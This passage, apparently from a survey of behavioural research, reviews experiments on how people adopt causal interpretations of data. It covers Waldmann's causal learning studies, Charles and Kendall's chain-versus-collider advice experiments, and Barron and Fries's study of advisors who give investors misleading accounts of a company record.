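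Waldmann also found that Shanks and Lopez were right that people assume an effect was present earlier when they have no information about it. In an experiment on substances in the blood of sick animals, students rated a redundant substance highly if they had no information about it in the first phase, but initially rated it lower if they learned that it had been absent then. Waldmann argues that the assumption comes from the causal model itself, because a disease that produces two substances now presumably produced both before. The causal story thus affected how students filled in missing data as well as how they read the data they had.

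*Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* reports blocking both when two causes preceded one effect and when two effects preceded one cause, as associative theories predict. Waldmann and Walker (2005) found that people distinguish causes from effects best when the task is easy and the causal structure has been conveyed convincingly. The most reasonable reading of the whole dispute seems to be that people can use the direction of causation when they learn from data, but don't always do so.

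### Which comparison to make

The direction of causation also matters when people decide what to compare. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001), in *Estimating causal strength*, studied this with three variables: an action, an outcome and a third variable related to both. They adopt a rule from philosophers and statisticians that the third variable should be held fixed if it is a separate influence on the outcome, but not if the action causes it. The same rule settled the earlier choice between two medical treatments.

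Their first experiment used a list of 80 samples of tropical fruit, some of which had been irradiated to improve their quality. The numbers of good samples were as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated | 16 of 36 (44%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Not irradiated | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Irradiation looks helpful overall but harmful within each group, another case of Simpson's paradox. Suppose first that A and B are two kinds of fruit, and that A keeps better. Most of the irradiated samples were of kind A, which made irradiation look better overall than it was. Weighting the two kinds equally, because there are 40 samples of each, shows that irradiation halves the share of good fruit, from 44% to 22%.

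Suppose instead that A means "still firm a week after treatment" and B means "soft", and that the importer chose at random which samples to irradiate. Irradiation then kept 36 of 40 samples firm, compared with 4 of 40 without it. Comparing only equally firm samples would ignore the main way irradiation helps. The overall figures are the right ones to use, and irradiation doubles the share of good fruit from 20% to 40%.

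Waldmann and Hagmayer gave the list to 36 students in Tübingen. They told one group, in one sentence, that the two pages showed two kinds of fruit, which irradiation probably affected differently. They told a second group that the samples had been divided at random between two investigators, one for each page, and they told a third group nothing about any division. The students rated the effect of irradiation from −10 (strong deterioration) to +10 (strong improvement). On average, the first group concluded that irradiation harmed the fruit (−4.3), while the second and third groups concluded that it helped (+5.2 and +4.8). Half of the students saw a list with the effects reversed, and these averages adjust for that.

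The students who heard about the investigators followed the rule, since it shouldn't matter who inspects a piece of fruit. But they had good reason to doubt what they had been told, because a random division would almost never give one investigator 36 of the 40 irradiated samples. Waldmann and Hagmayer acknowledge that an irrelevant variable should be unrelated to the treatment in a large, representative sample, but note that accidental correlations are common in small ones.

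A second experiment showed how easily people give up on the correct comparison. Forty students went through 80 cards, each describing a patient, to judge whether a new medicine relieved a symptom. They could not take notes or reorder the cards. Among all patients, 65% of those who took the medicine improved, against 35% of those who didn't, but it made no difference among men or among women. Half of the students read that the medicine was based on a hormone and might affect the sexes differently. On a scale from 0 to 10, these students rated the medicine 1.6 on average if the cards were sorted by sex but 4.5 if they were shuffled. Students without the hint gave average ratings of 4.9 for sorted cards and 3.6 for shuffled ones. So the hint helped only when the cards were already sorted by sex.

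The third experiment comes closest to the economic theories. Ninety-six students in Göttingen studied a list of 100 cases, and all judged the same effect. In one version, they judged whether genetically altered fruit damages the gut flora. Damage occurred in 66% of cases with the fruit and 24% of cases without it. But when the third variable was present, the rate was 80% with or without the fruit, and when it was absent, the rate was 10% either way. Only the role of the third variable differed between groups.

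The factorization formula also gives a prediction for each story, which the third column of this table adds:

| What students heard about the third variable | Example | Effect of the fruit under the formula | Average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a separate cause of the damage | Bacteria | None | 3.3 |
| It is a second effect of the fruit | Reddened skin | 42 percentage points | 5.7 |
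| It is an effect of the damage | Flatulence | 42 percentage points | 5.6 |
| It causes the alteration of the fruit | Irradiation | 42 percentage points | 6.7 |

(The ratings include students who saw the same list with invented chemicals in place of the fruit and the damage.)

The first story, the collider interpretation, produced significantly lower ratings than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. The formula implies this pattern, although the ratings under the collider were well above zero. Waldmann and Hagmayer note that people generally find it hard to recognise that an effect is zero, especially when the outcome often occurs without the supposed cause.

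All four stories conflict with the list. If bacteria were a separate cause, unrelated to the fruit, they would be equally common with and without it, but they were present in 80% of cases with the fruit and 20% of cases without it. Each of the other stories also implies that two variables are unrelated in some comparison where the list shows a strong relationship. The list fits a chain in which the fruit affects the third variable, which then affects the damage. It fits a common cause equally well, with the third variable affecting both the fruit and the damage. Waldmann and Hagmayer offered neither, so their experiment didn't test the chain that matters most in the economic work.

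None of the students noticed that the data contained a paradox. They seem to have used the story to choose a comparison, made that comparison and stopped. This is consistent with Spiegler's account of how people get from a diagram to a belief, but it gives little support to the idea that they first check how well the diagram fits the data. But nobody had asked them to check, or given them another story to compare it with. Waldmann and Hagmayer mention earlier work in which some people revised a wrong model after enough corrective feedback, and Steyvers and colleagues (2003) studied how well people work out causal structures for themselves.

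### Evidence in the order of a story

Jurors hear evidence piecemeal and have to construct their own causal account of it. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to choose a verdict individually. In their theory, jurors first turn the evidence into a story. They separately learn what each possible verdict requires, mostly from the judge's instructions, and then choose the verdict that best matches their story. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, treat this as one example of how people more generally summarise complex evidence before making a decision.

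A memory test gave the theory some support. Mock jurors were more likely to "recognise" a sentence as part of the trial if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict than if it belonged to the story behind a verdict they had rejected. But people might also choose a verdict first and then remember the trial in a way that justifies it, so this result doesn't show that the story led to the verdict.

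Changing the order of the evidence is a better test. The two psychologists arranged the same evidence so that one side's story was easier to build. Evidence presented in story order was more persuasive than the same evidence out of order. In one of these experiments, jurors remembered the evidence equally well under every arrangement, so the order didn't work by making them forget one side's case. The order also changed how much weight they gave to information about witnesses' credibility.

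The adoption rules described earlier cannot explain this, because reordering a fixed set of facts does not change how well a model fits them or what payoff it predicts. Ease of understanding seems to matter as well. When mock jurors judged the case only once, at the end, the story theory also described their judgments better than Bayesian updating did.

Coverage and consistency can also make a story convincing. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for, and consistency is the absence of contradictions within the story or between it and the evidence. Suppose money is missing from a shop, the cashier is in debt, and the alarm log shows someone came in at night. If the story is that the cashier took the money that afternoon to pay the debt, its coverage is incomplete because it doesn't explain the log. If the story also requires that nobody entered the shop that night, it is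 inconsistent with the log.

A story can account for every fact and still make those facts very unlikely, so coverage differs from fit. Economists have since tested whether coverage helps explain which causal interpretation people follow.

The students and mock jurors in these studies generally had nothing to gain from being right. Waldmann and Holyoak's students, for example, received course credit or five German marks for taking part. Their ratings also can't be checked against an exact prediction. Researchers can use the theory to calculate that irradiation reduces the share of good fruit by 22 percentage points, but not whether someone who believes this should answer −4 or −8. Each student heard only one causal story, so the ratings can't show whether people prefer the most hopeful story, the one that fits best or the one that is safest to act on. Jurors hear rival accounts, but they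 assemble the final story themselves, so a researcher can't calculate in advance what each of them should believe.

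## One table read as a chain or as a collider

Charles and Kendall paid their subjects for good decisions and showed many of them two rival interpretations of the same table. They calculated in advance the best choice for someone who believed each interpretation. Most of their results come from the May 2025 version of their paper, which combines online experiments from 2023 and 2024 with a small laboratory sample.

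### The task

Each subject saw a table with columns headed Choice, Z and Y. Choice was BLUE or GREEN, Z was a triangle or a hash sign, and Y was ON or OFF. The researchers used these labels so that nobody would bring in outside beliefs about what affects what. An earlier group saw the headings X and Payoff instead of Z and Y. The researchers changed the headings because some people might assume that a payoff can't cause anything.

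The main table, called Strong, has the same structure as the supplement table above. It has 16 rows, of four kinds:

| Choice | Z | Y | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | # | OFF | 4 |
| GREEN | # | ON | 4 |
| BLUE | # | OFF | 4 |
| BLUE | triangle | ON | 4 |

Subjects read that the table summarized thousands of past observations and that every row had occurred equally often. They also read that any relationships between the variables would continue, and that no hidden variable affected any of the three. They could therefore work out that their choice made no difference by counting rows.

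Subjects then used a slider to set a policy, the probability of choosing BLUE rather than GREEN. The slider had no default position. They received $1 if Y came out ON, minus a cost that rose with the square of the policy's distance from 0.5. Choosing only BLUE or only GREEN cost 17 cents, a third of what a subject could expect to earn from the Strong table. Subjects saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from experience.

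For each table, subjects first chose a policy with no advice. They chose again after a piece of advice appeared beside the table, and usually a third time after a second piece was added. Each subject worked through three tables, and the researchers paid them for one of the nine choices, picked at random. They told subjects that the advice might or might not be useful.

Under the chain interpretation, the advice is to choose BLUE more often than GREEN, because a triangle appears only with BLUE and Y is always ON when there is a triangle. Under the collider interpretation, the advice is to choose GREEN more often, because when Z is a hash sign, Y is always OFF after BLUE but can be ON after GREEN.

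Both patterns are in the table, but the causal models they suggest are wrong. In one, BLUE turns Y on by producing triangles. In the other, hash signs are an obstacle that exists regardless of the choice. Charles and Kendall described only the patterns because they didn't want to deceive anyone, so subjects had to infer the causes themselves.

Other tables changed the strength of the patterns or the effect of the choice. The last three columns give the policy that is actually best and those the factorization formula predicts for believers in each interpretation:

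| Table | How it differs from Strong | Best | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | – | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.22–0.41 |
| Noise | Z is altered in three rows, so the patterns usually hold but not always | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Masked | More symbols make the patterns harder to spot | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Null | Z is unrelated to Choice and Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causal Strong | Y is ON in a third of BLUE rows and two thirds of GREEN rows | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.08–0.21 |

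Tables in which the choice had a real effect had 12 rows, and they also came in Noise and Null versions.

Some subjects received a recommendation to choose BLUE more often, or GREEN more often, without any reason. Others saw an accurate summary next to either an interpretation or a recommendation without a reason. The summary included counts of how often Y was ON and OFF after each choice, and a recommended policy of 0.5, or "more GREEN" where GREEN really was better.

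In total, 1,527 Americans saw the Strong table online, and another 500 saw the tables in which the choice had an effect. A further 103 university students, 68% of them at graduate level, did the experiment in a laboratory at the London School of Economics.

### How far the interpretations moved choices

Before any advice, the average policy for the Strong table was 0.57, slightly above the best policy of 0.50. The average was 0.18 higher after the chain interpretation than after the collider interpretation. Both of these averages differed significantly from 0.50 in the directions the formula predicts. The laboratory results were very similar.

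The 2025 version shows these averages only in a graph, but in the 2023 version Charles and Kendall give the changes from the first choice for the 502 people who had seen the Strong table by then. The chain raised the average policy by 0.098, and the collider lowered it by 0.099. The average started at 0.57, which implies averages of about 0.67 after the chain and 0.47 after the collider. With the chain, the average was about two thirds of the way from 0.50 to the formula's prediction of 0.75. With the collider, it was at most a third of the way to the predicted range.

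Part of this shortfall appears even without a misleading pattern or any advice. In the table where GREEN was better and Z was irrelevant, the best policy was 0.25, but the average first choice was 0.33, only about two thirds of the way there from 0.50. Charles and Kendall suggest that subjects who are unsure treat the cheapest policy as a safe default. In line with this, subjects who felt more certain moved further from 0.50 after hearing the chain interpretation of the Strong table, but the difference was not significant for the Noise table.

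The formula also seems to overstate how much people respond to the cost of moving the slider. In an experiment from 2022, moving it cost twice as much, so the formula predicted shifts half as large, and average choices came very close to those predictions. When the researchers halved the cost, the formula predicted a shift of 0.25 for the chain, but the actual shift was about 0.17. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 2022 subjects also had 120 rows to read and the labels described a manager, an employee and a firm's profits.

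The chain interpretation misled people even when following it made Y less likely to be ON. In the Causal Strong table, BLUE halves the chance that Y is ON, but triangles still appear only with BLUE, and Y is always ON when they do. Someone who believes the chain should expect Y to be ON 60% of the time after BLUE and 40% after GREEN, but the true figures are 33% and 67%. After hearing the chain interpretation, many subjects chose BLUE more than half the time.

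Comparing their average with the best policy of 0.25 would exaggerate the harm, because people tend to stay too close to 0.50 anyway. Charles and Kendall therefore compared the average with the same subjects' first choices in the table where Z was irrelevant. The chain still pushed them towards BLUE, except when they also saw the accurate summary. For the Strong table, the summary weakened the chain's influence without removing it. One likely reason is that "GREEN works twice as often" is easier to keep in mind than "your choice makes no difference".

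The chain had an effect with the Causal Strong table even though the true model for that table also offers people control. The illusion of control, which is people's tendency to believe that they can influence outcomes due to chance, therefore may not fully explain why the chain might appeal to people looking at the Strong table, where the true model offers no control.

### Following advice or believing it

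Each interpretation ended with a recommendation, so people could also have produced the gap of 0.18 by following the recommendation without looking at the table, perhaps because they were inattentive or wanted to please the researchers.

To find these people, Charles and Kendall also showed everyone the chain interpretation next to a Null table, where it is plainly false. In this table, triangles are as common with GREEN as with BLUE, and Y is OFF in half of the rows with a triangle. The researchers then repeated their analysis without anyone who had moved even slightly towards BLUE, which excluded 47% of online subjects and 27% of laboratory subjects. The remaining subjects responded to the Strong table much as the full sample had, although the collider's effect was not always statistically significant.

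The test is strict and may have excluded some people unfairly. Subjects had already received a bare recommendation about the Null table, and some may have been reacting to that. But the number who moved suggests that many people follow advice without checking it.

The results across all subjects point the same way. After hearing the chain interpretation, people chose policies that were 0.07 higher on average for the Strong table than for the Null table. Charles and Kendall take this as evidence that the chain works better when its pattern is real. But more than half of that difference existed before anyone had given advice, when the average choices were 0.57 for the Strong table and 0.53 for the Null table. Hearing the chain moved people towards BLUE by only about 0.03 more when its pattern was real than when it was absent, so most of the average shift in the full sample probably came from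 following the recommendation. The subjects who ignored the chain when it was false and followed it when its pattern was real are better evidence for the theory.

The accurate summary also helps check whether subjects were just obeying the researchers. Someone who wants to please the researchers has no obvious reason to prefer the chain's recommendation to the summary's, and Charles and Kendall showed the two in random order. The chain still moved choices above 0.50. This doesn't fully rule out obedience, because a subject who wanted to follow both recommendations would choose something in between. Attentive subjects made similar choices, which makes the comparison more convincing.

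In one of the later treatments, the researchers asked 521 subjects directly about causes and paid them for accuracy. Those who had heard the chain interpretation, for example, estimated how likely it was that Choice affected Z, which affected Y. The average policy was about 0.41 higher among people who were certain of the chain than among those who gave it no chance. For the collider, it was about 0.15 lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance. So people who acted on an interpretation tended to believe the causal model behind it. But the belief may not always have come first, because people who had leaned towards BLUE from the start were also more inclined to believe the chain.

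The 2022 experiment controlled for the possibility that people like BLUE or prefer moving the slider upwards. Subjects saw both the Strong table and a version with the two actions swapped, so that the chain favoured the other action. The effects in the two versions were almost equal in size and opposite in direction.

### Why the chain leaves people further from the truth

People end up further from the best policy with the chain than with the collider. The same thing happens with the Noise table, where the formula predicts a slightly larger error for the collider, so a larger predicted error for the chain doesn't explain the difference.

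The difference comes from where people start. Charles and Kendall divided the online subjects by their first choice for the Strong table and measured how far each group moved after hearing an interpretation:

| First choice | Share of subjects | Change after the chain | Change after the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.48 | 25% | +0.21 | Little |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 25% | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Above 0.52 | 50% | Little | −0.21 |

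The two interpretations are about equally powerful. People change their choice a lot when an interpretation contradicts it and hardly at all when it agrees. (Some of the large changes would have happened anyway, because people whose first choice was extreme by chance tend to choose less extremely the next time.) But twice as many people start above the middle as below it. The average first choice is 0.57, so moving down by 0.10 ends 0.03 from the best policy of 0.50, while moving up by 0.10 ends 0.17 from it.

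Charles and Kendall think many subjects make high first choices because they have already found the chain themselves. First choices were higher for the Strong table than for the Null table, and the tables differ only in whether Z is related to the other variables. When the researchers asked other subjects to write advice about the Strong table, far more described the chain than the collider. This can't fully explain the high first choices, though, since the average for the Null table was also slightly above 0.50.

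The Masked table was meant to stop people from finding the chain unaided, but it only partly worked. The share of online subjects who started above the middle fell from 50% to 44%, and the average first choice moved 0.027 closer to 0.50. If people's own models explain the chain's advantage, the collider should do better with this table. It did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment supports the explanation but is a weak test of it.

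It is less clear why people find chains more easily. To find a chain, they have to notice how BLUE relates to triangles and then how triangles relate to ON, whereas to find a collider they have to notice what happens to Y under each combination of Choice and Z. Psychologists have also found that people tend to prefer explanations with a single starting cause, and a chain has one while a collider has two. *Decisions under Narrative Complexity* (Kaba, Küçükkolbaşı and Destan, 2026) reports a related online experiment in which adding a feedback loop to a causal narrative made it much harder to understand and act on than adding more variables to a chain did. The experiment did not test colliders, but its result fits the idea that chains are easy to follow.

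In their 2023 version, Charles and Kendall also considered whether people reject the collider because it is easier to refute, since unlike the chain it implies the wrong overall frequency of good outcomes. If many people had noticed this, those who started near 0.50 should have responded much less to the collider than to the chain. Their responses were nearly equal in size (−0.08 to the collider and +0.10 to the chain), so being easier to refute can explain little of the difference.

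### Why a bare recommendation works nearly as well

The bare recommendation to choose more BLUE led to nearly the same choices as the chain interpretation. In the 2023 version, the average was slightly higher with the recommendation, but Charles and Kendall found no significant difference between the two.

This fits poorly with the idea that people find an interpretation convincing because of how much of the evidence it explains, since the chain explains all three columns and the bare recommendation explains nothing. It also fits poorly with a simple use of the formula. Someone who takes "choose BLUE more often" to mean that BLUE directly affects Y only has to compare the BLUE and GREEN rows to see that neither colour does better.

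Charles and Kendall suggest that people supply the missing story themselves, since some have already found the chain and others look for a reason to choose BLUE once somebody recommends it. After the bare recommendation, policies were 0.05 higher for the Strong table than for the Null table, and 0.10 higher among people who saw the Strong table first. Both differences would be expected if people were using the patterns. But as with the chain interpretation, first choices already differed by 0.04, so the full sample provides little evidence that the recommendation led many more people to find a pattern.

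We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about how coverage works when people don't have the data. A recommendation needs no explanation if listeners can find one in the 16 rows in front of them. Listeners who have only heard a politician's claim about crime or taxes can't do this, and a fuller story may matter more to them. Charles and Kendall raise this as a question for future work.

### Two interpretations at once

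When subjects saw the chain and collider interpretations together, their average policy fell between the averages for each one alone. The same happened when they saw the chain interpretation with the accurate summary. The best-case, fit and worst-case rules don't predict this compromise, because under each rule people adopt a single model.

An average can fall in the middle even if nobody compromises, because half of the people might follow one interpretation and half the other. Choices would then form two clusters, but Charles and Kendall report in their 2023 version that the choices mostly formed one. They calculate that if everyone gave the chain the same weight, it would be 0.53 for the Strong table and 0.51 for the Causal Strong table.

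Average choices under the two interpretations differed significantly from 0.50 for both tables, and seeing competing advice didn't make subjects less confident, so people weren't simply getting confused and falling back on the cheapest policy. For the tables in which the choice had no effect, 65% of subjects rated the chain or collider interpretation as helpful when they saw it with the summary, and 70% rated the summary as helpful.

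The order of the advice mattered little. When both interpretations were on the screen, people who had seen the chain first chose policies 0.018 higher for the Strong table than people who had seen the collider first, which could easily be due to chance. Order had a clear effect only for the Masked table, where the difference was 0.076.

In the treatment that asked about beliefs, subjects who saw two interpretations gave each a probability, and in 92% of cases both probabilities were positive. On its own, this is weak evidence that people act on both interpretations, since someone who gives the chain 95% and the collider 5% would also count. People may also avoid answering 0% because it seems too confident. In 40% of cases, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, although the interpretations can't both be true. The results were similar without those cases.

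The link between these beliefs and choices is more informative. If people averaged the models as the formula implies, moving all their belief from the summary to the chain should raise their policy by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. The predictions for the other pairs follow in the same way, and the table compares them with the slopes that Charles and Kendall estimated:

| Belief moves from → to | Predicted change in policy | All subjects | Attentive subjects |
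|---|---|---|---|
| Collider → chain | +0.34 to +0.53 | +0.21 | +0.27 |
| Summary → chain | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Summary → collider | −0.09 to −0.28 | +0.01 | −0.17 |

Among attentive subjects, all three changes go in the predicted direction and are statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise because each comes from between 37 and 158 people. Still, the results fit better with people weighting several models than with people picking one and ignoring the rest. Charles and Kendall found that people were similarly willing to accept two models when asked about real topics such as gun rights.

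### Why this weighting is not Bayesian

A Bayesian would also weight several models, but would use the table to set the weights. The chain can't explain why, among rows with a hash sign, Y is ON half the time after GREEN but never after BLUE. With thousands of observations, a Bayesian who initially gave the summary any reasonable chance of being right would end up giving the chain almost no weight and choose 0.50.

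Perhaps some people who saw only the chain and the collider never considered that the choice might have no effect. (Even then, a Bayesian would have followed the chain almost entirely.) But subjects who saw the summary were shown the correct answer, with the counts and a recommendation to choose 0.50. They could check it by counting 16 rows.

In the 2022 experiment, people who saw the summary without a competing interpretation chose policies averaging 0.53 for the Strong table and 0.47 for the version with the actions swapped, so they didn't seem to distrust the summary itself. People mostly accept the correct account when they see it alone, but rely on it only partly when a false one appears beside it.

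Charles and Kendall think this happens because both pieces of advice point to something true. A subject who checks the chain's claims about triangles will find them correct, and may count this in favour of the causal model. To refute the model, the subject must also work out what else the table would contain if the model were true, and notice that it isn't there. Charles and Kendall suggest that people might be better at rejecting a false model if they had only an action and an outcome to consider.

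### How much the small stakes matter

Moderate mistakes in this experiment cost subjects very little, so they had little financial reason to check the advice carefully. A subject who chose 0.67 for the Strong table could expect to lose about 2 cents compared with choosing 0.50, and the researchers paid subjects for only one choice in nine. Charles and Kendall point out that an extreme policy would cost a third of the expected payoff, but most people didn't choose extreme policies.

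Carelessness alone wouldn't lead attentive subjects to follow the chain when its pattern is real and ignore it when it isn't, though low stakes could easily make people careless. The interpretations also influenced choices in the 2022 experiment, where the same mistake cost twice as much. For the Causal Strong table, someone who fully believed the chain would lose about 11 of the 54 cents they could have expected, yet the chain interpretation still influenced choices. These amounts are too small to show what people would do with their savings or their health at stake.

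The small stakes are a more serious problem for testing the best-case rule. For the Strong table, the chain predicts a payoff only 4 cents higher than the true one, which may be too little for hope to have much influence. In their 2023 version, Charles and Kendall acknowledge that people might adopt the more hopeful interpretation outright if the gap were wider.

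## One company record and rival claims about when it changed

Charles and Kendall wrote the interpretations in their experiments themselves. Barron and Fries had participants write interpretations for each other, and gave many of the writers a financial reason to mislead. Everyone saw ten years of successes and failures of an invented company. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that the chance of success was constant during each one's tenure, but they didn't know when the change had happened or what the two chances were. The rival interpretations therefore differed in their dates and chances of success but shared the same causal diagram.

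### Ten years that fit two opposite stories

The following record, made up for illustration, shows how much room this leaves (S is a success and F a failure):

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | F | S | F | S | S | S | S | F | S | F |

An advisor who wants the company to look good can say that the new chief executive took over after year 3. On that account, the old chief executive succeeded in one year out of three and the new one in five out of seven, which suggests a current success rate of 71%. An advisor who wants the company to look bad can say that the change came after year 7, which would mean the new chief executive succeeded in only one year out of three.

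The two accounts fit the record equally well. If the change came after year 3 and the rates were 1/3 and 5/7, the probability of this exact record is

(1/3) × (2/3)² × (5/7)⁵ × (2/7)² = 0.00225.

A change after year 7 gives the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the change really came after year 6, with rates of 4/6 before and 2/4 after. The fit of this true account is only 0.00137, so both false accounts fit about 1.6 times as well. An advisor who can choose the date and the rates after seeing the record can almost always find an account that fits better than the truth.

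A Bayesian would not adopt any one account. In the experiment, a computer picked the last year under the old chief executive from years 2 to 8, each equally likely, and picked each success rate from 0 to 100%, also with equal chances. Participants knew this. It implies the following for the record above:

| Last year under the old chief executive | Success rates before and after | Fit with those rates | Probability of this date | Estimate of the current rate, given this date |
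|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2, 5/8 | 0.00126 | 13% | 60% |
| 3 | 1/3, 5/7 | 0.00225 | 19% | 67% |
| 4 | 2/4, 4/6 | 0.00137 | 12% | 63% |
| 5 | 3/5, 3/5 | 0.00119 | 11% | 57% |
| 6 | 4/6, 2/4 | 0.00137 | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 5/7, 1/3 | 0.00225 | 19% | 40% |
| 8 | 5/8, 1/2 | 0.00126 | 13% | 50% |

(The estimates in the last column are less extreme than the observed rates because a few years of results are weak evidence about a rate that could have been anything.)

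Weighting the estimates by the probabilities of the dates gives about 55%. Someone who adopted a best-fitting account would answer 71% or 33%. Fries describes a later experiment with Tony Fan that tested whether well-fitting accounts make beliefs too extreme in this way. Participants who saw such an account formed more extreme beliefs than those who saw none, and they overreacted to recent data.

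An advisor can make an ambitious claim about the current rate look more plausible by changing the date and the earlier rate. With the true date and the true earlier rate, a claim that the current rate is 90% has a fit of 0.00018. If the advisor moves the change to year 3 and lowers the earlier rate to 1/3, the fit rises to 0.00087, almost five times as high. That is still well below 0.00225, so the advisor gives up some fit to make the more ambitious claim. A claim of 100% would be impossible because year 10 was a failure and the new chief executive was certainly in charge by then. Barron and Fries illustrate the same strategy with a true change after year 6 that the advisor moves to year 3.

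### Roles, pay and treatments

Barron and Fries recruited their participants online. In the main treatments, each person was an investor or an advisor for ten rounds. The advisor sent the investor a message with a date for the change, an earlier success rate and a current one. The investor saw the message together with the record and estimated the current rate.

Participants received £3.50 for taking part and could win another £3.75 in one round picked at random. The investor's chance of winning was 1 − (true rate − estimate)². There were three types of advisor, whose chances of winning also depended on the investor's estimate:

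- Up-advisors did better the higher the estimate was: 1 − (1 − estimate)².
- Down-advisors did better the lower it was: 1 − estimate².
- Aligned advisors did better the more accurate it was, exactly like the investor.

Investors knew that the three types were equally common, but they usually didn't know which type they had met. Nobody's pay depended on the date or the earlier rate, and nobody learned any results until the end.

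There were eight treatments, with 1,620 participants in total:

| Treatment | What was special about it | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Advisors knew the true date and rates as well as the record | 360 |
| Symmetric | Advisors knew only the record | 360 |
| Competition | A computer program sent the investor a rival account | The same 360 |
| Disclosure | Like Asymmetric, but investors knew their advisor's type | 180 |
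| InvestorPrior | Like Asymmetric, but investors first gave their own account of the record | 180 |
| PrivateData | Like Asymmetric, but advisors didn't see the record | 180 |
| Explanation | Investors saw complete accounts from InvestorPrior | 180 |
| NoExplanation | Investors saw only the current rates claimed in those accounts | 180 |

In the last two treatments, all participants were investors, and they gave their own account of the record before seeing the advice. In the other treatments, half were investors and half were advisors.

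### How far advisors moved investors

Up-advisors and down-advisors slanted their claims, and investors' estimates followed. The table shows the differences from aligned advisors in percentage points:

| | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Up-advisors' claims about the current rate | +12.0 | +12.5 |
| Down-advisors' claims about the current rate | −9.8 | −7.0 |
| Estimates of investors who met an up-advisor | +5.1 | +4.0 |
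| Estimates of investors who met a down-advisor | −6.4 | −5.6 |

In the Symmetric treatment, investors who met an up-advisor gave estimates 9.6 points higher than those who met a down-advisor, about half of the 19.4-point gap between the two types' claims. Barron and Fries compared advisors of different types who had seen the same record, so the records can't explain the difference in estimates. But the averages don't show whether most investors moved their estimates about halfway towards their advisor's claim, or whether some believed it completely and others ignored it.

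Bad advice made investors less accurate. In the Asymmetric treatment, they missed the true rate by 10.2 points on average after meeting an aligned advisor, and by 5.1 points more than that after meeting one of the other two types, according to the Barron and Fries preregistration report. Aligned advisors' own claims missed the true rate by only about 1.5 points. Investors would have been much more accurate if they had copied these advisors, but they couldn't tell which advisors were aligned.

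Investors also had little money at stake. In the round that counted, an error of 15 points cost an investor about 8 pence on average. An up-advisor who raised an investor's estimate from 55% to 65% gained about 30 pence. So advisors had more reason to work on their accounts than investors had to check them.

Advisors may also have changed which years investors paid attention to. In the Asymmetric treatment, a success in any year from 3 to 8 raised the investor's estimate more if the advisor had placed that year after the change. Barron and Fries suggest that an investor might reject the claimed rate but still accept the advisor's date. However, advisors probably claimed higher rates when more successes followed their chosen date, so investors who moved towards the claimed rate without thinking about the date could have produced the same pattern.

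### Does a better fit make an account more convincing?

To compare accounts across records, Barron and Fries divide each account's fit by the highest fit possible for its record. This index runs from 0, for an account the record rules out, to 1. In the illustration, the true account scores 0.61.

Investors gave estimates closer to an account's claim when the account fit the record better. Estimates were 15 points closer at the best fit than at the worst in the Asymmetric treatment, and 11 points closer in the Symmetric one. But this doesn't show that fit caused the agreement, because a claim that fits the record well is often close to what the investor would have estimated anyway.

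In the Asymmetric treatment, investors' estimates were 4.8 points further from the advisor's claim when several distinct explanations fit the record well, even after adjusting for the fit of the advisor's own account. Barron and Fries had predicted this, reasoning that investors would then be more likely to already have a good explanation of their own.

The InvestorPrior treatment comes closer to isolating the effect of fit, because it shows how far investors moved from their own first estimates. For each extra point of distance between the advisor's claim and their first estimate, investors moved about half a point more when the advisor's account fitted better than their own, and about a quarter of a point more when it fitted worse. But investors whose own accounts fitted poorly may also have been less confident and more willing to follow any advisor.

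The best evidence that an account's fit with the record matters in itself comes from the Competition treatment. Investors saw one account from a human advisor and one from a program, without knowing which was which. They won more often if they chose the account with the more accurate current rate. In four of the five rounds, the program gave the true current rate but picked the date and earlier rate either at random or to fit the record as well as possible. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the program's account fitted the record well.

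The true effect of fit is probably larger than this, because human advisors saw the program's account before writing their own. When the program's account fit the data better, they improved the fit of theirs, which would have won back some investors.

In the two explanation treatments, pairs of investors saw the same record and the same claim about the current rate, but only one investor in each pair saw an explanation, which gave the date of the change and the earlier rate. The explanation made no difference on average, but its quality mattered. The worst possible explanation left investors an estimated 3.1 points further from the claim than no explanation, while the best brought them only 0.8 points closer. The 3.1-point estimate is uncertain, but the difference between good and bad explanations is statistically significant.

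So a bad explanation seems to make a claim less convincing, while a good one adds little. Charles and Kendall's subjects likewise followed a recommendation without a reason nearly as often as one with a reason. In both experiments, people had the data in front of them and could look for a reason themselves.

### Competing with the truth

In the first round of Competition, the program sent the true date and both true rates. Investors chose the human advisor's account over the truth 49% of the time. Investors who tossed a coin would have done so about as often, so the figure doesn't show that the human accounts were especially convincing. It does show that investors as a group couldn't pick out the truth when they saw it. (A third of the human advisors were aligned, so some of their accounts may have been nearly as accurate.)

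The figure is also evidence against a strict version of the fit rule, because investors who always followed that rule would almost never choose the true account over a skilled advisor's.

Using data from all five rounds, Barron and Fries estimated that raising an account's fit index by 0.1 made investors about three percentage points more likely to choose it. Their estimate implies that an investor would choose the best-fitting account over one that the record rules out only about 80% of the time. In the illustration, the investor would choose the false account that puts the change after year 3 over the true account about 63% of the time.

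Advisors behaved as if they knew that fit mattered. In the Symmetric treatment, up-advisors claimed an earlier success rate 5.4 points lower than aligned advisors did, and down-advisors claimed one 7.3 points higher. We would expect this if they moved the date of the change so that the years on each side suited their claims. But advisors who only wanted to tell a story of improvement or decline, without thinking about fit, might do the same.

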